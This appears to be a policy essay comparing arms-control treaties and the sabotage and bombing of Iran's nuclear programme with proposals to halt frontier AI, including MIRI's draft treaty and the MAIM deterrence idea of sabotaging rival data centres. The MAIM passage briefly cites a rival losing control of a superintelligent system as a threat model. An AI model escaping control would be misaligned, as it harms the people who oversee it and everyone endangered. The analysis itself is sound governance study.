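| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Weakly, except by a few | Any state with a chemical industry | At declared sites | Other weapons | Gas attacks since 1915 | Inspectors report, states punish |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Moderately | Chemical companies in many countries | Yes, in the air | Yes, within years | Ozone hole | Trade bans and payments |
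| Halt on AI | Very strongly | A handful of companies, more later | At large sites | Existing and specialised AI, in part | Incidents, no catastrophe | Nobody yet |

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States offered to give up the atomic bomb, which no other country had, and place nuclear technology under international control. The idea came from a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department, whose advisers included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. They thought inspections could never be enough, so a United Nations authority would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the authority would have spread its plants across several countries, so that no single state would hold them all if the agreement collapsed. The plan also relied on "denatured" nuclear fuel that would be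 useless in a bomb, but no such fuel exists.

According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, this version relied on transparency and cooperation rather than immediate punishment. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the UN in June, added penalties that no country could veto, including possible atomic attack. He also wanted to start with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States gave up anything. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining cards were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

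The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with the opposite sequence. Every country would destroy its bombs within three months, and each would punish violators under its own laws. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, neither side showed any inclination to change its position over the next six months. However, Soviet documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection in November. But in August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up.

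On 30 December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council. It caused no delay, as the United States and the Soviet Union both kept working on bombs throughout the talks. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, and the number of bombs rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

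Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe call its failure "overdetermined", meaning several causes were each enough to produce it. American officials wanted the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe and expected their monopoly to last for many years. The Soviet government saw foreign inspectors as a threat to its survival, and Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine Moscow accepting any inspections thorough enough to satisfy Washington. An AI agreement faces the same difficulty, because a country that reassures its rival by declaring all its data centres also shows that rival what to attack.

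The case is also a warning to anyone who hopes that fear will be enough. In 1946 everybody knew what the bomb did, scientists were campaigning for international control, and many people expected the next major war to destroy whole cities. (Zaidi and Dafoe caution that this is a single case, and that one large shock might have changed the outcome.)

A halt on AI should in one respect be easier to agree on than control of atomic energy was in 1946. Nobody has built superintelligence, so no country would have to give up a weapon that its rival lacks, which was the hardest step to arrange then. But commercial interests make a halt harder, because private companies lead AI development and already sell AI around the world, while atomic energy in 1946 was a government project with no customers.

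### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The controls that replaced the Baruch Plan were much more modest. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, introduced partial controls, and suggests that these may be far more feasible than a single world monopoly. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in force since 1970, built on them. Five states that already had nuclear weapons kept them and agreed to pursue disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire any, in return for help with civilian nuclear technology, and had to accept IAEA inspections.

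More than 190 states have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today, and four of those (India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea) are outside the treaty. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that no country has built a nuclear weapon while under the treaty's inspections. Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Syria and Iran tried to cheat while they were members. North Korea got its weapon by withdrawing from the treaty in 2003, and it carried out its first test in 2006.

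Iraq came closest to building a bomb under inspection. Inspectors at the time checked the nuclear material and sites that a government declared, and they missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. The Gulf War, which was fought over Kuwait, stopped it. After the war, in 1991, coalition forces found evidence that the programme had a complete weapon design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms as enough for a bomb, and experts later judged that Iraq might have been less than a year from a test.

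Between 1991 and 1993 the IAEA's board decided that inspectors must check whether a declaration was complete as well as correct, which meant looking for hidden sites and material. An Additional Protocol, approved in 1997, strengthened their powers, and 133 countries had concluded one by the time CSIS wrote. Even so, the agency largely missed a reactor in Syria that Israel bombed in 2007. The same distinction applies to AI, where checking what a declared data centre is computing tests correctness and searching for hidden chips tests completeness. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for chips to fail first, and nuclear inspectors also failed on completeness in Iraq and Syria.

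Scholars disagree about how much the Non-Proliferation Treaty delayed the spread of nuclear weapons. Skeptics argue that states join because they already don't want nuclear weapons, so membership doesn't change what they do. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* counts 13 statistical studies, of which six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or none. In the most careful study, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu compared members with non-members that had seemed about equally likely to join. They estimated that a non-member had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 per cent for a member. States hide their nuclear ambitions, so the two groups may still have differed in ways the study couldn't measure, but those differences would have to be quite large to reverse the result.

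If these are the yearly chances that a country starts a programme, the average wait rises from 15 years outside the treaty to 88 years inside it. For one country, that is an enormous delay. But suppose that 30 countries are capable of building the weapon and decide independently. The chance that at least one of them starts in a given year is then

1 − (1 − 0.0665)^30 ≈ 87% outside the treaty

1 − (1 − 0.0114)^30 ≈ 29% inside it

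Even if every country belonged to the treaty, one would start a nuclear weapons programme about every three and a half years. Many of those programmes would fail or be slow, and the world has so far survived each new nuclear state. A halt on AI has less margin for failure, because the first secret project to succeed could end the halt. Korzekwa points out that a single powerful AI system may pose a global risk, in which case a regime as successful as the nuclear one would not be adequate.

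The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is under strain. Its review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, and Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) dates the last agreement to 2010. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes the deadlock to Iran. Negotiators had already cut a call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to their last arms limitation treaty, which expired in February, as Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports. The failed conferences are weak evidence that the treaty will collapse, because its obligations continue without a final document. They are better evidence of the resentment that builds when the strongest members keep nuclear weapons and the other members have given them up.

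A halt on AI could not be based on that bargain because the United States and China would have to stop first, which makes it harder to achieve than non-proliferation. The supply chain would be easier to control, however, because a single company in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, whereas many countries have uranium deposits.

### Scholars who reject the nuclear analogy

Some scholars think the comparison does more harm than good. The political scientist Michael Horowitz has argued that AI resembles electricity or the combustion engine more than a weapon, because it is an enabling technology with uses throughout the economy and the armed forces. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who regard AI as a "normal technology", oppose non-proliferation. They think the knowledge needed to build it is too widespread to contain, and that concentrating AI in a few hands would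 make society more fragile. They would rather invest in defences against misuse.

Even people who compare AI to nuclear weapons list many ways the comparison misleads. Zaidi and Dafoe note that a country can detect another's nuclear tests from outside, and that nuclear weapons stop adding much security once a state can reliably retaliate after an attack. They see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful. Maas argues that technologies states gave up on their own often took a long time to build, had an uncertain payoff and earned nothing along the way. AI is profitable at every stage, and he thinks it also lacks many of the features that made coordinated weapons bans possible.

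These objections are strongest against a plan to control AI in general. The MIRI draft would control only large training runs on specialised chips. Such runs are closer to a uranium enrichment plant than to electricity. Korzekwa argues that the nuclear lessons transfer well if powerful AI needs large, easily tracked facilities, and badly otherwise.

Frontier training currently needs such facilities, but the analogy will weaken as methods improve. Physics determines how much uranium a bomb needs, so the IAEA can use the same 25-kilogram threshold every year. If training methods improve threefold a year, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. If the uranium threshold fell that fast, it would be under one kilogram after three years, and inspectors would need a new system.

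### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins as weapons. Nearly 190 states belong to it. Nuclear inspectors could visit declared sites, but this convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may hold a veto.

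The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and was one of the three governments entrusted with its official copies, but it greatly expanded its own biological weapons programme at about the same time. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network that posed as a civilian drug company. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for military use. Korzekwa calls the programme the best example of a government secretly doing what nearly everyone considers unethical.

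In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed it. Outsiders learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Former participants have said that many of them assumed the Americans were cheating too, a natural assumption without inspections.

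This history casts doubt on the MIRI draft's reliance on whistleblowers to find small sites. Tens of thousands of people worked on the Soviet programme, yet no senior insider revealed it until more than fourteen years after the convention took effect. The draft's offer of asylum and protection might bring informants forward sooner, but a closed state could punish their relatives at home. A hidden AI project might also need only a few dozen staff, and so have fewer potential informants.

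There is no good estimate of how long the Biological Weapons Convention delayed the weapons it bans. It did not delay the Soviet Union at all. South Africa ran a secret programme in the 1980s while it was a member, and Iraq, which had signed but not ratified, made anthrax before 1991. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, partly because it saw little military use for them. Most members probably never wanted them either. The convention may have kept some states from reconsidering, but that is hard to observe. Members tried to add inspections in the 1990s, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft.

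Frontier AI development is easier to detect than a biological weapons programme. Satellites can identify a large data centre by its cooling equipment, whereas a weapons plant can use the same equipment as a vaccine plant. But it is harder to persuade anyone to give up AI, because there are few doubts about its military value. With biological weapons, generals doubted that they could aim a disease or protect their own troops from it.

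### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Armies used poison gas on a large scale from 1915. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned its use in war but let states keep stocks. The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 and in force since 1997, also bans possession and has 193 members. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt and North Korea have not signed it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which watched members destroy their weapons and regularly visits commercial plants that handle dangerous chemicals. Eight states declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agent. The United States destroyed the last of it in July 2023, eleven years after the treaty's final deadline. The OPCW says this was the first time an international body had verified the destruction of an entire category of declared weapons of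 mass destruction.

The Chemical Weapons Convention was only part of the reason the United States and Russia destroyed their chemical weapons. The US Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, and in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop production and make deep cuts. Both had nuclear weapons and modern conventional ones, so they gave up little. The convention probably did more to bring in countries with smaller stockpiles, such as India and Albania, and to let each side confirm that the other had finished destroying its weapons.

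Syria is the worst known violator of the Chemical Weapons Convention. It joined in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. The government later used sarin and chlorine, and OPCW investigators found it responsible for several attacks. After the government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said it suspected that more than 100 sites might remain, several times the number Syria had declared. Russia has also been accused of keeping nerve agents, after the poisonings of Sergei Skripal in 2018 and Alexei Navalny in 2020, but no member demanded a challenge inspection after either poisoning.

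The chemical weapons ban survived these violations because each one did limited damage. Hundreds of people died in Syria, but the attacks did not make chemical weapons normal elsewhere or force other states to rearm. A ban on superintelligence might not survive one comparable failure, which makes it harder to maintain. An order to stop would be easier to carry out for AI than for chemical weapons. Chemical agents leak and corrode their containers, and destroying them safely took decades, but an operator can switch off a data centre the same day.

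### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty with the best results, restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap and stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. Governments signed the protocol in September 1987, before researchers had established that CFCs had caused the hole. It came into force in 1989, and every member of the United Nations has since joined.

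The Montreal Protocol began with a plan to halve CFC use and became stricter as evidence grew and substitutes became available. Amendments in the early 1990s required rich countries to end production by 1996 and gave developing countries until 2010. Members could not buy CFCs from countries outside the protocol, so countries that stayed out would lose most of the market. A fund paid for developing countries to convert their factories. The MIRI draft would use a similar mix of reward and exclusion.

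Members of the Montreal Protocol have phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it lists. In a 2009 simulation led by NASA scientists, two-thirds of the ozone layer disappeared by 2065 without controls. The UN's 2022 scientific assessment projected that the layer would return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. The simulation probably overstates the treaty's effect, because it assumed that CFC production would have kept growing by 3 per cent a year. The United States had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that countries would have made many of the early cuts anyway in their own interest.

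Cheating on the Montreal Protocol was unusually easy to detect because monitoring stations measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one of them, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although declared production was close to zero. Within a year another group had traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell sharply. Even though the gas spreads around the whole planet, the evidence took about six years to be published. Secret AI training leaves no such trace in the air, and a six-year delay in detecting it would be far too long.

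The Montreal Protocol had to change products used by hundreds of millions of households, from refrigerators to car air conditioning. A halt on AI would be easier in this respect, because it could stop new training and leave existing chatbots in use. The great difficulty for AI is the lack of a substitute. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, opposed regulation for years but supported an international limit from 1986, when it could expect to sell replacements. Once factories had converted, almost nobody had a reason to go back to CFCs. AI developers could sell existing models and specialised systems during a halt, but neither would replace what they hope to earn from more capable models, so the pressure to resume training would last as long as the halt.

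## Delay by sabotage and force: Iran's nuclear programme and proposals for AI

Governments that cannot get a treaty, or do not trust one, have sometimes tried to stop a rival's weapons programme by sabotage or attack. Israel has worked against Iran's nuclear programme in this way for about twenty years, mostly in secret until June 2025 and since then in open war alongside the United States. In 2022, lc proposed a containment strategy for AI on LessWrong that was modelled on Israel's policy towards Iran, but lc wanted to use only peaceful persuasion on AI researchers.

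lc described Israel as pessimistic about its defences. It had built missile interceptors but did not count on them to stop every nuclear warhead, so it also tried to delay the weapon with sanctions, sabotage and efforts to make Iranian scientists defect. Israeli planners would not have been impressed by the objection that Iran would get the bomb eventually. Iran might never get it, or might get it only after everyone now living in Israel had died, and every year without it was worth having anyway. lc thought people who were equally pessimistic about alignment should value delay in the same way. In 2022 the policy seemed to be working, but the record since then is much less encouraging.

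### What each step gained

Enriching natural uranium for a bomb means raising the share of the isotope that makes the bomb explode. Power stations use uranium enriched to about 5 per cent, while bombs need about 90 per cent. Most of the enrichment work is in the early stages, so uranium at 60 per cent needs little further work to reach bomb grade.

Some published estimates of delay give the time Iran would need to rebuild what it had lost. Others give the breakout time, which is how long Iran would take to make enough bomb-grade uranium for one weapon once it had decided to. Neither is a forecast of when Iran will have a bomb, because that also depends on whether its leaders want one. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, did make a forecast in *Iran Will Probably Still Get Nukes* (Bateman and Acton, 2026), an interview published in June. He gave even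 odds that Iran would test a weapon within three years.

| Step | Estimated effect | Who estimated it | What Iran did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions, 2006–15 | No agreed figure | – | Kept enriching, then negotiated |
| Cyberattack on the Natanz plant, 2009–10 | 18 months to 2 years lost | Obama administration, as the New York Times reported | Replaced the machines and installed thousands more |
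| Nuclear agreement, 2015 | Breakout time up from 2–3 months to a year | Obama administration | Kept to the limits until 2019 |
| US withdrawal, 2018 | Breakout time down to about 12 days by 2023 | Colin Kahl, US Defense Department | Exceeded the limits in stages |
| Sabotage at Natanz, April 2021 | At least 9 months to restore output | Intelligence officials, as the New York Times reported | Began enriching to 60% within a week |
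| Israeli and US strikes, June 2025 | A few months | US Defense Intelligence Agency, early assessment | Shut out inspectors |
| The same strikes | 1 to 2 years | US Defense Department, July 2025 | |
| The same strikes | "Many years" | Israel Atomic Energy Commission | |
| War from February 2026 | Even odds of a test within 3 years | Acton | Closed the Strait of Hormuz, kept inspectors out |

### Threats, sabotage and sanctions

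The longest delay may have come from a threat of attack that was never carried out. Iran ran a secret weapons programme until 2003, when it stopped because of international pressure and the risk of a military attack, according to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, a study of Iranian strategy. American forces had invaded neighbouring Iraq that spring. US intelligence agencies judged that until mid-2024 Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable weapon. It kept improving its enrichment so that it could build a bomb quickly if it chose to, a strategy specialists call hedging.

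The cyberattack on Natanz, which American and Israeli agencies reportedly carried out, broke about a thousand centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Some experts doubted the official estimate of the delay because output soon recovered. But Meir Dagan, the departing head of Israel's foreign intelligence service, said in January 2011 that Iran would not have a bomb before 2015. Assassins, whom most observers believe Israel sent, killed four Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2012. Yet by 2013 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, roughly twice as many as before the attack.

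Sanctions did not stop the centrifuges either, but they made the programme expensive. Iran's oil exports fell by about half after the United States and the European Union tightened their measures in 2012. Acton thinks the breadth of the coalition mattered most. Russia and China were also willing to impose sanctions, and to lift them for a good enough deal, which gave negotiators a lot of leverage.

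### The 2015 agreement

Iran agreed to give up about two-thirds of its centrifuges and almost all its enriched uranium, and to enrich no further than 3.67 per cent. In return, other governments lifted sanctions. The agreement ran to 159 pages because it had to specify exactly what Iran could keep and how inspectors would check. Acton distinguishes breakout, in which a country uses its declared sites, from "sneak-out", in which it builds secret ones. The Obama administration promoted the deal as a way to prevent breakout, but the agreement also had many provisions against sneak-out, which Acton considers the greater danger.

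The agreement's main limits would have expired after ten to fifteen years, and it did nothing about the armed groups that Iran supports across the region. Despite these weaknesses, *Miscellanea* (2026), an essay on the war, describes it as a useful way to contain Iran at low cost.

President Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear deal in 2018. Iran kept to the deal's limits for another year and then began to exceed them. Sabotage seems to have hastened this. After the assassination in November 2020 of the scientist who had led the old weapons programme, Iran's parliament passed a law that required enrichment to 20 per cent and restricted inspections. The attack on Natanz the following April was meant to gain time, and it cut output for months. But within days Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, which brought it much closer to bomb fuel. Iran may have wanted to do this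 anyway as a bargaining move.

### The strikes of June 2025

During the regional war that began in October 2023, Iranian officials threatened for the first time to build a bomb if their enemies crossed certain lines. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* finds that Iran's ability to build a bomb may have discouraged a stronger American response at first. As Iran's other defences weakened in 2024, its leaders probably came to see the programme as something they had to protect, and it eventually drew an attack.

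Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. Estimates of the delay ranged from a few months to many years, partly because officials were estimating different things. Acton agrees that Iran would need many years to rebuild a programme of its former size. But Iran had made it that large so that it would look civilian, since fuelling a power station takes far more centrifuges than making a bomb. A small plant would be enough for a weapon and would take less time to build.

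Israel's Atomic Energy Commission said the setback could last indefinitely if Iran did not get access to nuclear material. When the bombing began, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Acton believes that much of it survived in tunnels at Isfahan that are too deep for American bombs, and satellite images show that Iran reopened some of the entrances between the two wars. He cannot be sure, because the material takes up little space and inspectors have not seen it since the bombing began. If he is right, Iran still has access to nuclear material, and the commission's condition is not met.

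The strikes also deprived other governments of their best source of information. IAEA inspectors had visited Iranian facilities almost daily before June 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Afterwards Iran kept them away from the bombed sites. On 12 June Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were due there the next day, Weiss (2026) reports in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile*. The bombing began that day and prevented the visit, and the agency still cannot confirm exactly where the plant is.

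### The 2026 war and the position in December

The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, eight months after strikes that the Pentagon expected to delay Iran's nuclear programme by one to two years. They had other aims too, including regime change, and they killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil, and Acton argues that the rise in oil prices was politically intolerable in the United States. A ceasefire followed in April. In June the two sides signed a memorandum that offered Iran money and sanctions relief in return for reopening the strait and talking about its nuclear programme.

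Acton estimated that month that Iran could build a bomb in less than a year if nobody interfered. Fear of further attacks would slow it down, because Iran would probably have to move uranium, equipment and people above ground, where they are vulnerable. He thinks Khamenei wanted the option of a bomb but had not decided to build one, and that his son and successor may show less restraint. If the yearly chance of a test were constant, even odds of a test within three years would mean about a 21 per cent chance each year, and a one in ten chance that Iran went a decade without testing.

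Some of the news since June points to a longer delay. The United States now blockades Iranian ports, so Iran has less money than Acton expected, though he doubts that money is the main obstacle to building a bomb. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council in October that he had seen no attempt to repair the damaged sites, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). This is reassuring about those sites, but Acton would worry more about a secret one.

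In November the agency reported that it could not locate the 440.9 kilograms of uranium or rule out that Iran had diverted some of it. The agency thinks that this uranium, if enriched further, would be enough for up to ten weapons. In September its board had referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Iran refuses to readmit inspectors to the damaged sites until the war is definitively over. Iran's deputy foreign minister suggested that the agency probably wanted to find out how well American weapons had worked. A government that feared attacks on its data centres could have the same suspicion about AI inspectors.

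Talks took place at the United Nations in September and then stalled, according to Khaleej Times' *Mediator Qatar says efforts ongoing to revive US-Iran talks, despite months-long break* (2026). JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reports that American aircraft struck an Iranian missile site as late as 17 November. On 4 December Trump said that new Israeli strikes would "make sense" once Israel had a new government. According to sources cited in CBS News' *Live Updates*, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's outgoing government had been considering such strikes in late November. Continued strikes and talk of more are hard to reconcile with the claim that the 2025 strikes delayed Iran's nuclear programme by many years, although Netanyahu's opponents point out that renewed fighting could also keep him in office.

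### Agreement and force compared

For three and a half years, the 2015 agreement kept Iran about a year away from having enough fuel for a bomb. Inspectors could confirm this, and the deal killed nobody. So far, Iran has not built a bomb under the use of force either, but that approach has led to two wars in nine months and left other governments unsure where the uranium is.

The comparison gives the agreement too much credit, because the deal was partly a result of coercion. Sanctions helped bring Iran into negotiations, and the risk of attack had helped stop its weapons programme in 2003. The deal also collapsed after a change of president in one member state, which is a bad sign for a halt on AI that would have to last for decades. Acton thinks the threat of attack was always more useful than an attack, because the wars revealed how much of the programme American bombs could not reach.

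Force also becomes less reliable the longer a programme must be held back. Suppose each round of strikes gains two years, the top of the Pentagon's estimate for the 2025 strikes, and has a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying what matters. Holding a programme back for twenty years takes ten rounds, and the chance that all ten succeed is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. Israelis sometimes call such a policy "mowing the grass". Acton objects that it assumes the attackers can reach every site, will always have good enough intelligence and will keep public support at home, and he doubts all three.

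Attacks can also make a government want the weapon more. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that Iraq responded by starting a secret weapons programme, the one that inspectors later missed. Israel had more success when it bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007. Syria did not retaliate, and nobody has found evidence that it rebuilt the reactor. But Syria's programme, unlike Iran's, depended on a single building.

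### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known proposal to delay AI by threat comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They consider how a government would respond if a rival seemed close to superintelligence. The rival might lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and perhaps gain weapons that made other countries' nuclear arsenals useless. Either way, the government would have a reason to disable the project. They argue that if every state knows this, none will dare to bid for dominance.

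They call this stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that restrained the nuclear powers in the Cold War. They think it already describes the position of the leading AI states. A state's options would escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and, in dire circumstances, wider hostilities. They expect that physical strikes would probably be unnecessary.

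States would have to maintain MAIM, as they do nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make the steps of escalation clear in advance, build large data centres far from cities and keep AI chips away from rogue regimes. States would also let rivals inspect their AI projects closely enough to tell a dangerous one from a consumer chatbot. They would agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the superpowers limited missile defences in 1972 so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

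MAIM is not a halt, and *Superintelligence Strategy* does not intend the stand-off to last for decades. The paper rejects a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the same hazardous capabilities that would trigger it, and because without verification each side would suspect the other of secret work. MAIM appeals to people who doubt that a treaty is possible, since it could postpone superintelligence without long negotiations. But it also needs good information about rivals, so the lack of verification is a problem for it as well.

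The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also weaker than MAIM's name suggests. A nuclear power can wait until an enemy attacks and then retaliate, but under MAIM a state has to act before any attack, based on its own judgement of how far a rival has got.

### Seeing the project and recognising the danger

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) questions whether governments could make that judgement reliably. Chips and data centres are the easiest to watch, but they may be a poor guide to progress. DeepSeek surprised American policymakers in January 2025 with a model that owed much to better algorithms. At least a dozen American laboratories work on frontier models, many of them at several sites. China can probably spy on them more easily than the United States can spy on Chinese laboratories, which would give the United States more reason to fear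 a surprise.

Iran was in some ways an easy case. Inspectors visited constantly, Israeli intelligence had penetrated the programme, and the physics of uranium gave everyone the same measure of progress. Even so, the IAEA still cannot find one of the enrichment plants. AI has no such shared measure. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about AI systems that do AI research entirely by themselves, which could produce ten years of progress in one year. But an outsider would struggle to distinguish this from a laboratory where people direct the work and AI systems do most of it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* identifies a related assumption behind using force to stop AI, which is that other states can detect a certain level of progress and interrupt it before anyone builds a system smarter than people.

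Mistakes in either direction could be harmful. A government might miss a real breakthrough, or it might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service and conclude that it was trying to build superintelligence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival has a 2 per cent chance of being dangerously close in any given year, that intelligence agencies would notice nine times out of ten, and that they would raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of the other years. The chance of a true alarm in a given year is then 1.8 per cent and of a false one 4.9 per cent, so nearly three alarms in four would be false. AI Frontiers adds that each side would know the other might attack by mistake, which gives both a reason to strike first.

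Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that capable states would probably threaten to sabotage a project they saw as an imminent danger to their survival. They see the stabilising measures as redirecting an impulse that would exist anyway. That is a reasonable defence of the measures, but it does not show that they would be enough. *Superintelligence Strategy*, for example, suggests inspection by AI systems that keep each side's secrets, but such systems do not yet exist. AI Frontiers nevertheless considers MAIM a necessary starting point and would add more indicators and clear thresholds for action. Wildeford is more sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

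History also casts some doubt on the claim that a great power would act. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It decided not to, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Nor did the United States attack the Soviet programme while it still had a nuclear monopoly. Israel or the United States did bomb nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran, but none of these countries had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. These cases show that approaching a dangerous threshold can attract an attack, but they are much weaker evidence of what the United States and China would do to each other.

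### Retaliation and what survives an attack

MAIM can remain stable only if the victim of sabotage responds with restraint. Covert sabotage might allow that, since the victim may not know who was responsible or even that anything had happened. But secrecy weakens deterrence, because a government that blames a failed training run on a software fault learns nothing about its rival's resolve. An open attack makes that resolve clear but is much harder to ignore. Iran is far weaker than the United States but still disrupted the world's oil supply for months. China could retaliate by attacking American data centres or cutting off the supply of chips from Taiwan, and it has nuclear weapons.

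Hendrycks and colleagues make a good case that data centres are easy targets. A large one needs a power supply and cooling that cannot be hidden, and they estimate that building one underground would take three to five times as long as building on the surface. Iran's centrifuges and uranium were much easier to bury. However, a state that expected attacks could spread its chips over many smaller sites, which are harder to find, and better training methods would make those sites more useful every year. The threat of attack might therefore slow the largest projects and push others into hidden sites.

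Destroying a data centre would destroy its chips, but copies of the model's weights may be stored elsewhere, and the researchers would still know how they trained it. The researchers would be in much the same position as Iran with its uranium in the tunnels. The length of the delay would depend mostly on how soon they could get new chips. A chip embargo might extend it to years, but only if the countries that make chips and chipmaking equipment took part.

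### Force as the last resort of a treaty

In a 2023 article, Yudkowsky called on governments to be willing to bomb a data centre that broke an international ban. The MIRI draft agreement also allows force, but only as a last resort after a chip embargo and sanctions.

A treaty would remove some of the guesswork in MAIM. Its members would not have to judge whether a rival was close to superintelligence, because a training run above 10^24 FLOP would be a violation whatever the model could do. A government thinking of cheating would also know the limit. But inspectors would still have to find any hidden chips before members could bomb the site.

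The threat would be credible mainly against small states. The agreement's governing council would act only by consensus, so it could not order strikes on the United States or China without the target's consent. Enforcement between the two countries would depend on each one's own threats, which is close to the situation Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

Most of these strikes would also be hard to justify in law. The UN Charter bans force except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation. Some lawyers extend self-defence to an attack that is about to happen, but a training run that might one day produce a dangerous system is a much more distant threat. Israel claimed self-defence when it struck Osirak in 1981, but the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike. A new treaty could change the rules among its members, but it could not bind a country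 that refused to join. The Security Council could authorise force against such a country unless one of its five permanent members vetoed it.

The laws of war would restrict the targets too. Attackers may strike only military objectives and must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. A data centre that trains a banned model may also serve banks and hospitals, and the power station that supplies it probably heats homes. Strikes on remote sites would kill fewer people but cause no less disruption. Iranian officials counted more than a thousand dead after the twelve-day war in June 2025, and Iranian missiles killed about thirty people in Israel.

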